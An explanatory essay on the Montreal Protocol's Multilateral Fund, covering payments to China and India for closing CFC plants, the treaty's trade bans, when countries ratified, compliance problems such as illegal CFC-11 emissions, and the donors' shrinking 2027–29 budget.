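India's case shows how far apart the estimates could be. India asked for $250 million to end its CFC production, while the World Bank put the cost at $179 million, according to *To fix the hole* (2000), a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. After four years of argument, India and the developed countries met in Beijing in late 1999. India lowered its demand to $101 million, and the developed countries offered $59 million. They settled on $82 million, close to the midpoint of those two offers and less than half of the Bank's estimate.

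Four companies were to benefit: SRF, Navin Fluorine, Gujarat Fluorochemicals and Chemplast. India would receive $12 million immediately, $22 million over the next two years, and then $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. More than half of the money would arrive in the last eight years, so the Fund still had something to withhold as the plants wound down. The payments compensated producers for meeting yearly ceilings on production, according to a government statement quoted in edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. The grant also included technical assistance, according to Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000). The grant was all India could expect for ending production, so the companies could not ask for more if their losses were larger than they had predicted.

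China had agreed to close its CFC plants for $150 million, or about $3 per kilogram of annual production. According to the World Bank's project record, *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*, China produced 50,351 tonnes in 1997, weighted by ozone-destroying power, and was to reach zero by July 2007. India produced about 23,000 tonnes by Down To Earth's figures, so its deal was worth about $3.60 per kilogram. The analysts the magazine cited considered this a good result for India. The price per kilogram alone can't show whether the gap reflects differences in costs or in bargaining.

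A later agreement with China was meant to close some loopholes. In 2013 the Committee granted $95 million over four years towards ending China's production of HCFCs, to help cut output by 47,000 tonnes by 2015. China agreed to dismantle production lines for the uses that the treaty controls. According to UNEP (2013), plants that took the money could not switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, which the treaty allows. The Fund would check progress before paying more, and would deduct from later grants any interest that China earned on the money. *China Receives US$95 Million Grant* (World Bank, 2013) describes the arrangement as an exchange of funds for "verified annual reductions", so by this stage the Fund was buying cuts more than it was reimbursing costs.

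### Costs with a price, and costs without one

The method worked best for things that people buy and sell. Suppliers could quote a price for gas detectors, refrigerants, patents and training courses, and an engineer could check whether a factory needed them. Lost profit was harder to price because it depended on forecasts of demand, prices and how long a plant would otherwise have stayed open. In India's negotiation, the highest figure, $250 million, was more than four times the lowest, $59 million. But everyone was arguing about an amount of money, and each side could accept a compromise. The current rules for HFC producers go further than the 1990 list by explicitly covering lost profit, dismantling, and compensation for workers who lose their jobs.

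None of the headings on the list covers national security, military strength or the value of being ahead of a rival. The Fund had little need for such headings, because giving up CFCs did not make a country weaker than its neighbours. After a conversion, a country still had its refrigerator industry. Closing a CFC plant ended a business, but the rich countries were closing theirs too, and earlier.

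Governments also had motives that the calculation ignored. Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* identifies three influences on China's decisions to join the treaty and comply with it. The Fund's money played a key role, but China also wanted to look like a responsible country, and the government agency in charge of the work wanted more authority. The last two may help explain why China accepted payments that covered only its companies' costs.

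Incremental cost measures what a change costs a factory, which can differ from what it takes to persuade a government. For ozone, the factors left out of the calculation mostly favoured cooperation, so a payment based on factory costs could be enough. If a government had believed that giving up CFCs would leave it exposed to a rival, the formula would still have produced the same figure per kilogram, and the government could reasonably have refused it.

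## Was it the money or the threat of trade bans that brought countries in?

The money and the threat of trade bans probably brought in different countries. Many small countries that imported their CFCs joined before the Fund existed, and fear of losing their supplies is a likely reason. China and India could make their own CFCs and joined only after the donors had agreed to pay. Researchers disagree about how much each incentive mattered, and the dates when countries joined settle only part of the argument.

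### What Article 4 banned

Article 4 of the Protocol restricts trade between members and states outside the treaty. Under the 1987 text, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members by January 1990. From January 1993, Article 5 members could not export the chemicals to non-members. Other members could, but those exports counted toward the treaty's limits on their own consumption. The London Amendment replaced these export rules with a ban for every member that accepted the amendment.

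The ban also covers products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The members considered extending it to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. Barrett recounts that they dropped the idea after experts advised that it would be impracticable. An inspector can check a refrigerator for the chemicals, but can't tell by looking at a circuit board whether the factory cleaned it with CFCs.

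A country outside the treaty could therefore lose its suppliers if it bought CFCs abroad, and its customers if it sold refrigerators abroad. Each amendment renewed the pressure, because a member that does not ratify an amendment counts as an outsider for the chemicals it adds. For example, a country that had ratified the original treaty but not the London Amendment could trade CFCs with other members, but not methyl chloroform (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023, *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*).

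### A threat that members rarely had to carry out

Barrett argues that the ban worked as a threat and that members never had to impose it. But the import ban had been binding since 1990, when most states were still outside the protocol. At first it did them little harm, because few of them made CFCs to export, and those that imported CFCs could keep buying from members until 1993. By then about half of the world's states had joined.

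Members can also suspend a country that breaks the treaty's rules, and that country could then lose its trading rights or its funding. They had never done so by 2022, according to Lundberg and colleagues. The biggest challenge came from Russia, which announced it could not meet a 1996 deadline. The treaty's Implementation Committee threatened sanctions, and this threat, together with an offer of money, led Russia to prepare a plan to comply, according to *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998).

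A threat can succeed without anyone carrying it out. Barrett gives the example of the tariffs that the United States put on imported steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization found that they broke its rules, and the European Union prepared tariffs of its own on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both parties hoped to win in the 2004 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

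The target has to believe the threat, however, and threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out usually hurts the country that made them. If a member left a climate treaty, for instance, the others could retaliate by polluting more, but they would damage their own climate. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban, by contrast, protected the members that imposed it from leakage, the shift of production to countries outside the treaty, so they had good reason to enforce it even if it persuaded nobody to join.

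Barrett also points out that more severe punishments are usually less credible threats. A threat to end all trade with countries outside a climate treaty would hardly be credible, since making almost anything produces some greenhouse gases. The ozone ban covered a small group of chemicals and products, so members could enforce it without giving up much trade. But its narrow scope also limited the harm to a country that made its own CFCs and sold most of its refrigerators at home.

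### DeSombre and Barrett on what moved countries

DeSombre accepts that the ban worked on countries that used CFCs but did not make them, since joining was the obvious way to secure their supplies. She doubts it could have persuaded the producers to join. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, according to figures Pfluger cites. They could supply themselves and might also have supplied other countries outside the treaty, forming a separate trading bloc. Importers could then have bought from that bloc, and the ban would have lost its force against them too. DeSombre therefore credits the Fund with making universal participation possible. Kerr (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, also considered it impossible to coerce countries as large as China and India through trade sanctions and diplomatic pressure alone.

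Barrett has given the trade ban more credit, writing in 1998 that it had made participation "virtually full". Brack (1996), in a book on the treaty's trade provisions, also concluded that they had contributed significantly to attracting members.

*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) presents the payments and the trade ban as parts of a single design. The payments cover the agreed incremental costs, so a developing country is no worse off for joining, and the ban makes every country worse off if it stays out. Poor countries would have had little to lose by refusing if they had only been offered payments, and a ban without payments would have forced them to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused.

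Barrett adds that the ban was legitimate because every member had a voice in the process that produced it. But the ban came from the 1987 negotiations, and this description fits the London negotiations better. Kerr notes that developing countries strongly opposed limits under a treaty they had not helped to develop.

DeSombre and Barrett differ in emphasis, but both think that the trade ban influenced importers and that the payments mattered. They disagree about whether the ban had any effect on the largest producers.

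### The condition for joining

A simple inequality can represent both arguments. A country gains by joining the treaty if:

**b + T + s ≥ c**

- **b** is the benefit to the country of the ozone that its own cut protects.
- **T** is the payment it receives for joining.
- **s** is what it would lose from trade exclusion if it stayed out.
- **c** is what it would cost the country to comply.

The benefit b is usually small because it leaves out the ozone protection from other countries' cuts, which the country gets whether or not it joins. Joining also avoids the trade loss s, so the smallest payment that will bring a country in is c − b − s, or zero if that figure is negative.

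The following table applies the condition to two countries, with invented figures.

| | Importer | Producer |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone benefit of its own cut (b) | 1 | 5 |
| Loss from trade exclusion (s) | 12 | 20 |
| Cost of compliance (c) | 10 | 100 |
| **Smallest payment needed with the ban** | **0** | **75** |
| Smallest payment needed without the ban | 9 | 95 |

The importer joins without payment because its ozone benefit and the trade loss it avoids by joining add up to 13, which is more than its cost of 10. For the producer, the same two amounts add up to only 25, against a cost of 100, so it needs a payment of at least 75. The ban cannot bring the producer in by itself, as DeSombre argues, but it lowers the payment needed from 95 to 75.

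The producer's case also shows why Barrett wants full compensation as well as a ban. If the producer receives exactly 75, it loses 20 by joining, compared with never having its trade threatened by the treaty (5 + 75 − 100 = −20). It would also lose 20 by staying out, so it has no reason to prefer joining. If it receives its full cost of 100, it gains 5 by joining and still loses 20 by staying out. That gap of 25 gives the donors some protection if costs rise or part of the money doesn't arrive.

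The Fund pays agreed incremental costs, which is close to full compensation. Under that rule the importer would receive 10, although it would have joined without payment. This money would be wasted if the only aim were to get countries to sign, but it makes the treaty fairer and helps a poor country keep its promises.

In Kerr's model, governments, like companies, can exaggerate their costs, so an offer generous enough for countries with high costs will overpay those with low costs. A country could also break its promise after the rich countries have made their own cuts and still enjoy the benefit. Kerr's solution is to tie part of the payment to the cuts that the country delivers, as the Fund now does.

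### Why the ban grew stronger as more countries joined

The trade loss s depends on which other countries have joined the treaty. When membership is small, an outsider can trade with other outsiders and loses little. As more of its suppliers and customers join, it has fewer countries left to trade with, so its loss grows.

Suppose the importer's loss from staying out rises in proportion to the share of its CFC trade that is with members, reaching 12 when every other country has joined. It will join without payment only if that loss is at least 9, which happens once members account for three-quarters of that trade. Now suppose one large producer stays outside and supplies 40 per cent of what the importer buys. The importer's loss can't exceed 7.2, so it will stay out unless someone pays it at least 1.8. If the donors pay the producer to join, the importer loses its alternative supplier and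 joins without payment.

A payment to one large producer can therefore bring in many importers that receive no money. DeSombre imagined the reverse, a trading bloc in which a large producer outside the treaty lets importers stay out too. The trade ban could work well only if no large supplier stayed outside, and export controls on AI chips may share this weakness.

### When countries joined

UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009) lists the date each member ratified the Protocol. The table counts the ratifications by period.

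| Period | New members | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| To December 1988 | 30 | Original treaty signed |
| January 1989 to the London meeting, June 1990 | 28 | Treaty takes effect; import ban begins |
| July 1990 to December 1991 | 15 | Fund created and starts work |
| 1992 | 23 | London Amendment takes effect |
| 1993 | 34 | Export restrictions begin |
| 1994 to October 2009 | 66 | Membership becomes universal |

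Of the 58 members at the time of the London meeting, 29 were developing countries, if Malta, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates count as such. The Fund did not yet exist, so none had received money from it. Twenty of the 29 had joined since the members' first meeting in May 1989.

Malta and the United Arab Emirates were heavy users outside Article 5, so they could expect neither extra time nor money. Something other than payment must have brought them in, and both were small economies with good reason to worry about access to imports. The United Arab Emirates did not accept the London Amendment, which created the duty to contribute to the Fund, until 2005.

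Only 15 countries joined in the eighteen months after the Fund was created, about half as many as in the eighteen months before. Then 41 joined between July 1992 and June 1993, in the six months on either side of the start of the export restrictions. Five of these were new states formed from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. This timing is what one would expect if importers waited until they were about to lose their supplies.

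Other events in 1992 could also explain the rush. In June, more than 150 countries signed the climate convention at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which may have made governments more willing to join other environmental treaties. The London Amendment took effect in August, and later that year the members made the Fund permanent.

The larger developing countries followed no single pattern:

| Country | Joined the Protocol | Accepted the London Amendment |
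|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 31 March 1988 | 11 October 1991 |
| Venezuela | 6 February 1989 | 29 July 1993 |
| Brazil | 19 March 1990 | 1 October 1992 |
| Argentina | 18 September 1990 | 4 December 1992 |
| China | 14 June 1991 | 14 June 1991 |
| South Korea | 27 February 1992 | 10 December 1992 |
| India | 19 June 1992 | 19 June 1992 |
| Indonesia | 26 June 1992 | 26 June 1992 |

DeSombre gets some of these dates wrong. She writes that China joined "immediately" after the Fund's creation, followed by India and Brazil in 1992. India did join in 1992, but China took almost a year. Brazil had joined three months before the London meeting and accepted the amendment in 1992. Her list of the major users that had joined by the London negotiations also leaves out Brazil.

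Brazil may still have had the money in mind. A ratification takes effect after ninety days, so Brazil became a full member on 17 June 1990 and Chile on 24 June, just in time to take part in the London meeting's decision on the Fund.

Mexico doesn't fit well with the view that CFC-producing countries had to be paid to join. It made its own CFCs, yet it was the first country to ratify the Protocol, more than two years before the Fund was created. One plausible reason is that Mexico depended heavily on trade with the United States and had more to lose from trade bans than China or India did. DeSombre also reports that Mexico and Venezuela showed early interest in giving up the chemicals on the rich countries' timetable, so they may have expected lower costs.

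### What statistical studies have found

Few statistical studies address the question. Lundberg and colleagues mention one earlier economic study of countries' decisions to join, published by Beron and colleagues in 2003. Lundberg and colleagues examine whether trade agreements led countries to ratify four of the Protocol's amendments sooner. They leave out the original treaty because most countries had joined it before trade agreements began to mention ozone.

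The researchers combined UNEP's ratification dates with a World Bank database of regional trade agreements, which lower trade barriers between two or more countries. Forty-four of these agreements had a clause requiring members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Protocol. The first of these, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect in 1994. For each year that a country had not yet ratified an amendment, the researchers counted its trade agreements and the ozone clauses in them. They estimated how these counts related to the country's chance of ratifying that year.

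The table shows the estimated increase in a country's yearly chance of ratifying, using two models. The Cox model compares countries that have gone equally long without ratifying, allowing for their region, income group and Article 5 status. The Poisson model allows for all of each country's fixed characteristics and for events that affected every country in the same year.

| Amendment | Per trade agreement, Cox | Per trade agreement, Poisson | Per ozone clause, Cox | Per ozone clause, Poisson |
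|---|---|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | 36% | 45% | 30% | 22% |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 14% | 33% | 34% | 180% |
| Montreal (1997) | 5% | 61% | 10% | 112% |
| Beijing (1999) | 8% | 48% | 16% | 77% |

These are relative increases. If a country had a 10 per cent chance of ratifying the London Amendment in a given year, one more trade agreement would raise that chance to about 14 per cent.

The results for ozone clauses in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) are weaker than they look. None of the four Cox estimates for the clauses differs reliably from zero. The Poisson estimates do, but that model compares each country with its own earlier years, which can produce a positive result even if the agreements had no effect. A country drops out of the data once it ratifies, so its ratification always falls in its last recorded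 year, when its count of agreements and clauses is usually highest. Controlling for each year's events should remove only some of this bias.

No trade agreement contained one of these clauses until 1994, so for the first two amendments they can only have influenced countries that were already late. A government that signs many trade agreements may also be quick to join treaties of every kind.

The study supports the idea that countries ratified partly to protect their trade, but it can't show whether trade mattered more than money. Its models leave out the Fund's payments, and they measure a country's involvement in trade agreements rather than what it would lose under Article 4.

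Lundberg and colleagues also report that Article 5 countries took 6.9 years on average to ratify the original Protocol, compared with 4.7 years for other countries. For the London Amendment, the averages were 7.8 and 4.4 years. Many developing countries evidently felt no great urgency, even with money on offer and a trade ban in force.

### What the dates cannot separate

Donors offered money to all Article 5 countries at about the same time, while the trade ban was tightening for every country outside the Protocol. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to compare similar countries, some of which faced only the ban and others of which were offered only money. The heavy users that did not qualify for Article 5 come closest to this, but they are few and unusually rich.

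The order of events is harder to interpret because countries could anticipate both the fund and the trade restrictions. The members set up their working group on finance in May 1989, so the twenty developing countries that joined over the following year knew that a fund was possible. A country that joined early could also help design it. Importers could see the export restrictions coming years ahead. A government may decide to join long before its legislature ratifies, so even the rush of 1992–93 could reflect decisions from 1990 or 1991.

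Other changes made joining more attractive in the same years. The evidence on the ozone hole grew stronger, substitutes became available, and companies that made them wanted a worldwide market.

Some countries stayed out for years despite both incentives. Afghanistan and Bhutan joined in 2004 and Iraq in 2008. For a country that uses very little of the chemicals, every term in the joining condition is close to zero, so war or a shortage of officials can easily delay joining for a long time. Timor-Leste was the last to join, on 16 September 2009. The Protocol and the Vienna Convention thus became the first treaties in UN history to be ratified universally, according to *Treaties and Decisions*, a page on the treaty secretariat's website.

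### The likeliest explanation for importers and producers

The wish to keep their supplies explains why small importers joined better than the money does. Dozens of countries joined before the Fund existed or around the time the export restrictions began, and few joined in the months after the donors agreed to pay. This evidence is circumstantial, and some early members may have joined because of diplomatic pressure or concern about the ozone layer. The Fund probably made the decision easier for later members, since it promised to cover their costs.

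For China and India, money was very probably necessary. Both stayed out until the donors had agreed to pay, as they had publicly warned they would, even though the import ban was already in force. Each also accepted the original treaty and the London Amendment on the same day, which fits with wanting the treaty only in its amended form, although many smaller countries that joined late did the same.

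The trade ban probably still had some influence on China and India. Pfluger concludes that payments were the main reason both countries joined, but that India also wanted to avoid trade sanctions. His comparison of two Chinese industries supports this view. Refrigerator makers exported much of their output and wanted to keep trading with members. Foam makers sold mainly within China and had no foreign customers pressing them to change, so they switched because of the Fund's money. This evidence concerns why companies gave up the chemicals, but the government had to consider the same interests when it decided whether to join.

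Mexico and Brazil both made CFCs and joined before the Fund existed, so not every producer had to be paid first. Payment mattered most for producers with a large home market and relatively little to lose from the trade bans. There were few such countries, and China and India were the most important. Once they joined, they could no longer supply countries outside the Protocol, so paying them also strengthened the ban against those countries.

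## Did the countries that were paid, and those that paid, keep their side of the bargain?

Both sides mostly kept their promises. Developing countries gave up CFCs and halons, although some expanded production first, while that was still legal. Emissions of one CFC from eastern China rose again years after the Fund had paid China to close its CFC plants. Donors have refilled the Fund every three years since 1991, but in November 2026 they agreed to provide less than 60 per cent of what the treaty's experts thought developing countries would need.

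### The compliance record

By November 2026 the treaty's members had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer, but they could not have achieved this phase-out alone.

The Multilateral Fund says its work has ended 510,094 tonnes of consumption and production of ozone-depleting substances since 1991, with each substance weighted by its power to destroy ozone. This total counts a kilogram twice if a developing country both made and used it. The Fund also reports that developing countries covered by Article 5 of the Protocol have completely phased out CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and the pesticide methyl bromide, and it expects them to phase out HCFCs by 2030.

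"Completely" covers only the uses that the treaty controls. Exporters may still fumigate goods with methyl bromide before shipping or in quarantine to kill pests. As a result, the amount of methyl bromide in the air has stopped falling, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), which covers a meeting of the treaty's members in Bangkok. Over the past decade, China and New Zealand have sharply cut their use of it, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs considerably. Companies may also use controlled chemicals as raw materials for other products, and recent findings suggest that these processes leak more than experts had assumed.

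By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 members had reported the data that the treaty requires for 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Armenia, Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe were late. At their meeting that November, the members closed a case against Libya, which had returned to compliance on HCFCs. North Korea had not, and the members suspended its right to trade HCFCs with any of them, the first time they had suspended a country's trading rights.

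Rich countries also had compliance problems. In the 1990s smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Europe, where new supplies were scarce and heavily taxed. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs then in use may have come from the black market. Many buyers were garages refilling old car air conditioners, because converting a car to a new refrigerant cost $200 to $800. Some smuggled CFCs came from Russia, which had missed its own deadline, and some from developing countries, where production was still legal. DeSombre expected the trade to fade as the old cars wore out.

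### Building up before the freeze

Until July 1999 an Article 5 country could legally increase its use of CFCs, and it had two financial reasons to do so. The treaty would freeze its consumption at its 1995–97 average, so using more in those years raised its later limit. The Fund would then pay to remove whatever the country had built up.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country used 100 tonnes of CFCs a year and the Fund paid $10 for each kilogram of annual use it ended. The country could expect $1 million for stopping. If it doubled its use before the freeze, it could expect $2 million and would also have benefited from the extra CFCs in the meantime. Economists call this moral hazard, where a promise to cover a cost weakens the reason to avoid it.

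DeSombre reports that the major producers among developing countries increased their output. By 1999 China made 90 per cent of the world's halons. That share was so high partly because rich countries had decided to stop making them, but halon emissions were also rising by 3 per cent a year.

The clearest case came in 1996, when China asked the Fund to pay for converting one halon plant while it was building others. DeSombre thinks this followed the letter of the rules but went against their spirit.

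The Fund and the treaty's members responded in several ways:

- **A cut-off date.** The Executive Committee refused to pay for closing or converting any plant built after August 1995. A company could no longer build a plant and expect the Fund to buy it out.
- **A test of national use.** A country that wanted money to close or convert a production plant had to show that its overall consumption of the chemical was falling. This dealt with China's request, which the cut-off date alone did not, because the plant to be converted could be an old one.
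- **A penalty for missing data.** From 1994, a country that failed to report its baseline consumption within a year of the Committee's accepting its country programme could lose its Article 5 status. Without a baseline, nobody could tell whether it had cut anything.

DeSombre adds that the Committee barred Article 5 countries from building new plants after December 1995. But China was still building halon plants in 1996, apparently without breaking any rule, so the bar must have allowed some construction. The Committee's real power was over money, and it used that power more fully in the later agreements that paid for national cuts in instalments.

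These measures left the reward for a higher baseline in place. A factory that existed in 1995 could run at full capacity through 1997 and raise the level of the freeze. Growing output also gave producers more bargaining power. In 1999, while donors were negotiating the Fund's next budget, Malaysia indicated that it would have to delay its CFC phase-out unless more money became available.

In 2000, DeSombre thought it an open question whether developing countries would phase out CFCs, and at what price. They did, and China and India closed their CFC plants for modest sums. The developing countries' initial buildup therefore cost the donors some money and exposed the ozone layer to some years of extra emissions, but it did not wreck the agreement.

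### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 was one of the most widely used CFCs, especially for making insulating foam. It leaves the atmosphere at a known, slow rate, so scientists can calculate global emissions from how fast its concentration falls. In 2018 researchers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that its concentration was falling more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production.

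In 2019 a second group of scientists located much of the source. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded pulses of CFC-11 when the wind blew from China. The group combined these measurements with weather models and estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the world's other industrial regions, so nobody knows where all of the rest came from.

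Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that works undercover, exposed illegal production of CFC-11 in China. It found evidence that foam makers were using the chemical because it was cheap and worked well. Much of the gas stays trapped in foam for decades, and air samples detect only what escapes, so the illegal factories had probably made considerably more than the samples showed.

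The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–18 average, and emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level.

The Fund's Executive Committee also cut agreed funding by $252.7 million, according to *Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues, 2023). The paper calls this a financial penalty and refers to a revised funding agreement with China. The cut exceeded the $150 million that China originally received for closing its CFC plants.

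The Fund could impose such a penalty only because it still owed China money. Their agreement on CFC production had ended years earlier, so the Committee must have deducted the penalty from funding for later work, most of which concerned HCFCs.

It is unclear how much the penalty contributed to the fall in emissions. Chinese inspectors had begun acting in 2018, before the Committee's decisions, and the publicity embarrassed a government that wanted to look responsible. The episode does show that a government's promise and a closed factory do not guarantee an end to production. China had dismantled its known CFC plants, but people still knew how to make CFC-11 and customers still wanted it.

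### The missing HFC-23

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and chemical raw material. It does not harm the ozone layer, but a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can capture and destroy it, but doing so costs money and produces nothing they can sell.

Two of the treaty's expert panels have estimated HFC-23 emissions, one by adding up what governments report and what known factories are likely to release, and the other by measuring how much of the gas is in the air and calculating emissions from that. In November 2025 the panels told the treaty's members that the second method gave a total 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher. The difference has roughly the same warming effect as 140 million to 195 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

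The wide gap dates from about 2015, the year the market in credits for destroying HFC-23 ended. Companies in developing countries had earned these credits under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, and sold them to buyers in rich countries. Some factories may have stopped destroying the gas once nobody paid them to, but the experts called any such link speculative. They had also found no new industry that could explain the gap.

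The politics have been harder than with CFC-11. In 2025 one delegation wanted the experts to say more about the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the members removed the reference, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They also deleted a proposal urging the Committee to give developing countries adequate funding to reduce HFC-23 emissions. A year later, in Kigali, they encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

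One reason for the difference is that any large new source of CFC-11 was almost certain to be illegal. HFC-23 comes from factories that can operate legally, so a high reading could mean a broken promise, faulty equipment or poor bookkeeping. More monitoring stations would narrow the possibilities. In November 2026 the members discussed building them, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on operating arrangements with the countries that would host them.

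### What the donors have paid

The donors' side of the bargain was to provide steady funding. The second budget, for 1994 to 1996, was $455 million, almost twice the first budget's maximum. From then until 2023, every three-year budget included between $400 million and $500 million in new contributions, and leftover money from earlier periods often made the total higher. The table shows the first two budgets and the three most recent.

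| Period | Total budget | New contributions | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–93 | Up to $240 million | Up to $240 million | None |
| 1994–96 | $455 million | $455 million | Not included |
| 2021–23 | $540 million | $475 million | $65 million |
| 2024–26 | $965 million | About half | About half |
| 2027–29 | $695 million | $360 million | $335 million |

Contributions stayed steady in dollars, so they fell in real terms. Dreyfus and colleagues calculate that the Fund's second budget, $455 million in 1994, would have been worth close to $1 billion in 2023. The 2024–26 budget was the largest ever in nominal terms, but after inflation it was about the same size as the second.

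Payments have sometimes been late. According to DeSombre, donors had contributed a little over $847 million by early 1999. The first two budgets came to $695 million and two years of the third period had passed, so by a rough calculation donors were at least $100 million behind. The treaty counts Russia and other former communist states as developed countries, so they owed contributions throughout the economic collapse of the 1990s, and several fell into arrears.

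Donors eventually paid most of what they pledged. They had contributed about $4.4 billion by May 2023, according to Dreyfus and colleagues, and the Fund puts all pledges up to 2025 at $5.14 billion. Donors had therefore paid about 86 per cent of the total, before counting any later payments.

Decisions can also be late. IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* reports that the pandemic delayed members' agreement on the 2021–23 budget until July 2022, halfway through the period. Some recent complaints about unpaid dues concern a different account, the much smaller trust fund that pays for the treaty's secretariat and meetings. The secretariat warned in 2026 that this trust fund could fall below its required reserve by 2031.

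### New duties under the Kigali Amendment

The Fund's work should have been nearly finished by now. It continues partly because the members extended the treaty to HFCs, whose use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year by 2016. The Kigali Amendment, which they adopted that October after seven years of talks, requires countries to cut HFCs in stages:

| Group | First limits | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
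| Developed countries | 2019 | 85 per cent by 2036 |
| Most Article 5 countries | 2024 | 80 per cent by 2045 |
| Article 5 countries on a later timetable | 2028 | 85 per cent by 2047 |

Almost all members have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Fund has approved first-stage plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million in total.

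allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news story of 18 November, reports 176 ratifications out of a possible 198. Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Ukraine are among the countries that still have not ratified.

The Kigali Amendment meant donors were paying some countries twice, first to phase out an ozone-depleting substance and then to phase out its replacement. This happened because the members had changed their minds about what they wanted countries to give up, not because anyone had cheated. Under the treaty's principles, each such change creates a new claim on the Fund.

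### The American position in 2025 and 2026

The United States cut international spending sharply in these years. *How the End of USAID Eroded Global Environmental Goals* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that it cancelled $1 billion a year in environmental aid. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson) found that American contributions to many international organisations ended in the 2025 budget year. These cuts made other governments doubt how much the United States would offer next, but they do not show whether it paid its share to the Multilateral Fund.

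The United States stayed in the ozone treaty. Its delegates took an active part in the Bangkok talks in July 2026 and argued for a smaller budget. They said the previous one had far exceeded developing countries' needs, and that the experts were "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". Japan, Canada and the European Union joined them in asking for estimates based on countries' actual consumption, rather than the maximum the treaty allows, which the experts had used.

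The United States was therefore bargaining over how much it would pay, as it had in 1990, and this time other countries were too. The sums at stake were small for a country of its size. Under the treaty's 25 per cent ceiling, its share of the new contributions agreed that November would be at most $90 million over three years.

### The 2027–29 budget

The treaty's experts first estimated that developing (Article 5) countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–29. After the Bangkok talks they lowered this to $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (5 November 2026). The figures are high because these countries must finish phasing out HCFCs by January 2030 and the last of them begin limiting HFCs in 2028.

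The members met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November and agreed on $695 million in the early hours of the last day. This consists of $360 million in new money and $335 million left over from earlier budgets. The total is 41 to 57 per cent of what the experts had estimated, and the new contributions are the smallest since the Fund's first budget. In 2023, by contrast, the experts called for at least $1 billion and the members approved nearly all of it.

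This could be read as a retreat by the donors. Besides the American cuts, Germany did not deliver the €6 billion in climate finance it had promised for 2025 (Eckstein 2026, *Multilateral climate funds*). China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon had argued in Bangkok that developing countries' needs were growing and that the budget should match the experts' figures. Small countries added that training technicians and customs officers costs them nearly as much as it costs a larger country, however little refrigerant they use.

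The donors' explanation is that the Fund already had plenty of money. Much of the money carried over in recent budgets came from projects that the pandemic delayed and from the revised agreement with China, so a penalty for CFC-11 reduced what donors had to pay later. New Zealand complained that overestimates leave large sums unspent. The experts had also assumed that every developing country still outside the Kigali Amendment would join, which they conceded was optimistic.

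Spending figures support the donors up to a point. In 2025 the Executive Committee approved projects worth $138 million, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025). That was less than half the average annual share of the $965 million budget. Three years at that pace would cost about $415 million, well within the new budget.

But 2025 may be a poor guide, because the Committee didn't agree its price limits for HFC conversions until December 2024. Companies had little reason to submit expensive factory projects before they knew how much the Fund would pay. Approvals should rise as the 2028 and 2030 deadlines approach.

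The unspent money also explains only part of the gap. If donors had accepted the lowest estimate and subtracted the $335 million, they would have owed $895 million in new contributions, but they agreed to $360 million. That figure is justified only if the experts overestimated needs by more than $500 million, which is possible but would be a very large error. Both readings are probably partly right, in that the leftover money gave donors a respectable reason to pay less when they already wanted to. The donors' figure will have proved too low if the Committee has to turn down or postpone sound projects before 2029.

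### Promises that outlast the money

Developing countries have accepted limits on HFCs that tighten until 2047, but donors have agreed on money only until 2029, so six more budgets will have to follow. India and China worried about this mismatch in 1990. Donors have since kept paying through recessions, changes of government and a pandemic, which should have reassured both countries somewhat. The arrangement was also cheap, with the Fund approving an average of about $130 million a year since 1991, shared among dozens of countries. Even so, donors balked in 2026 when the estimated bill rose.

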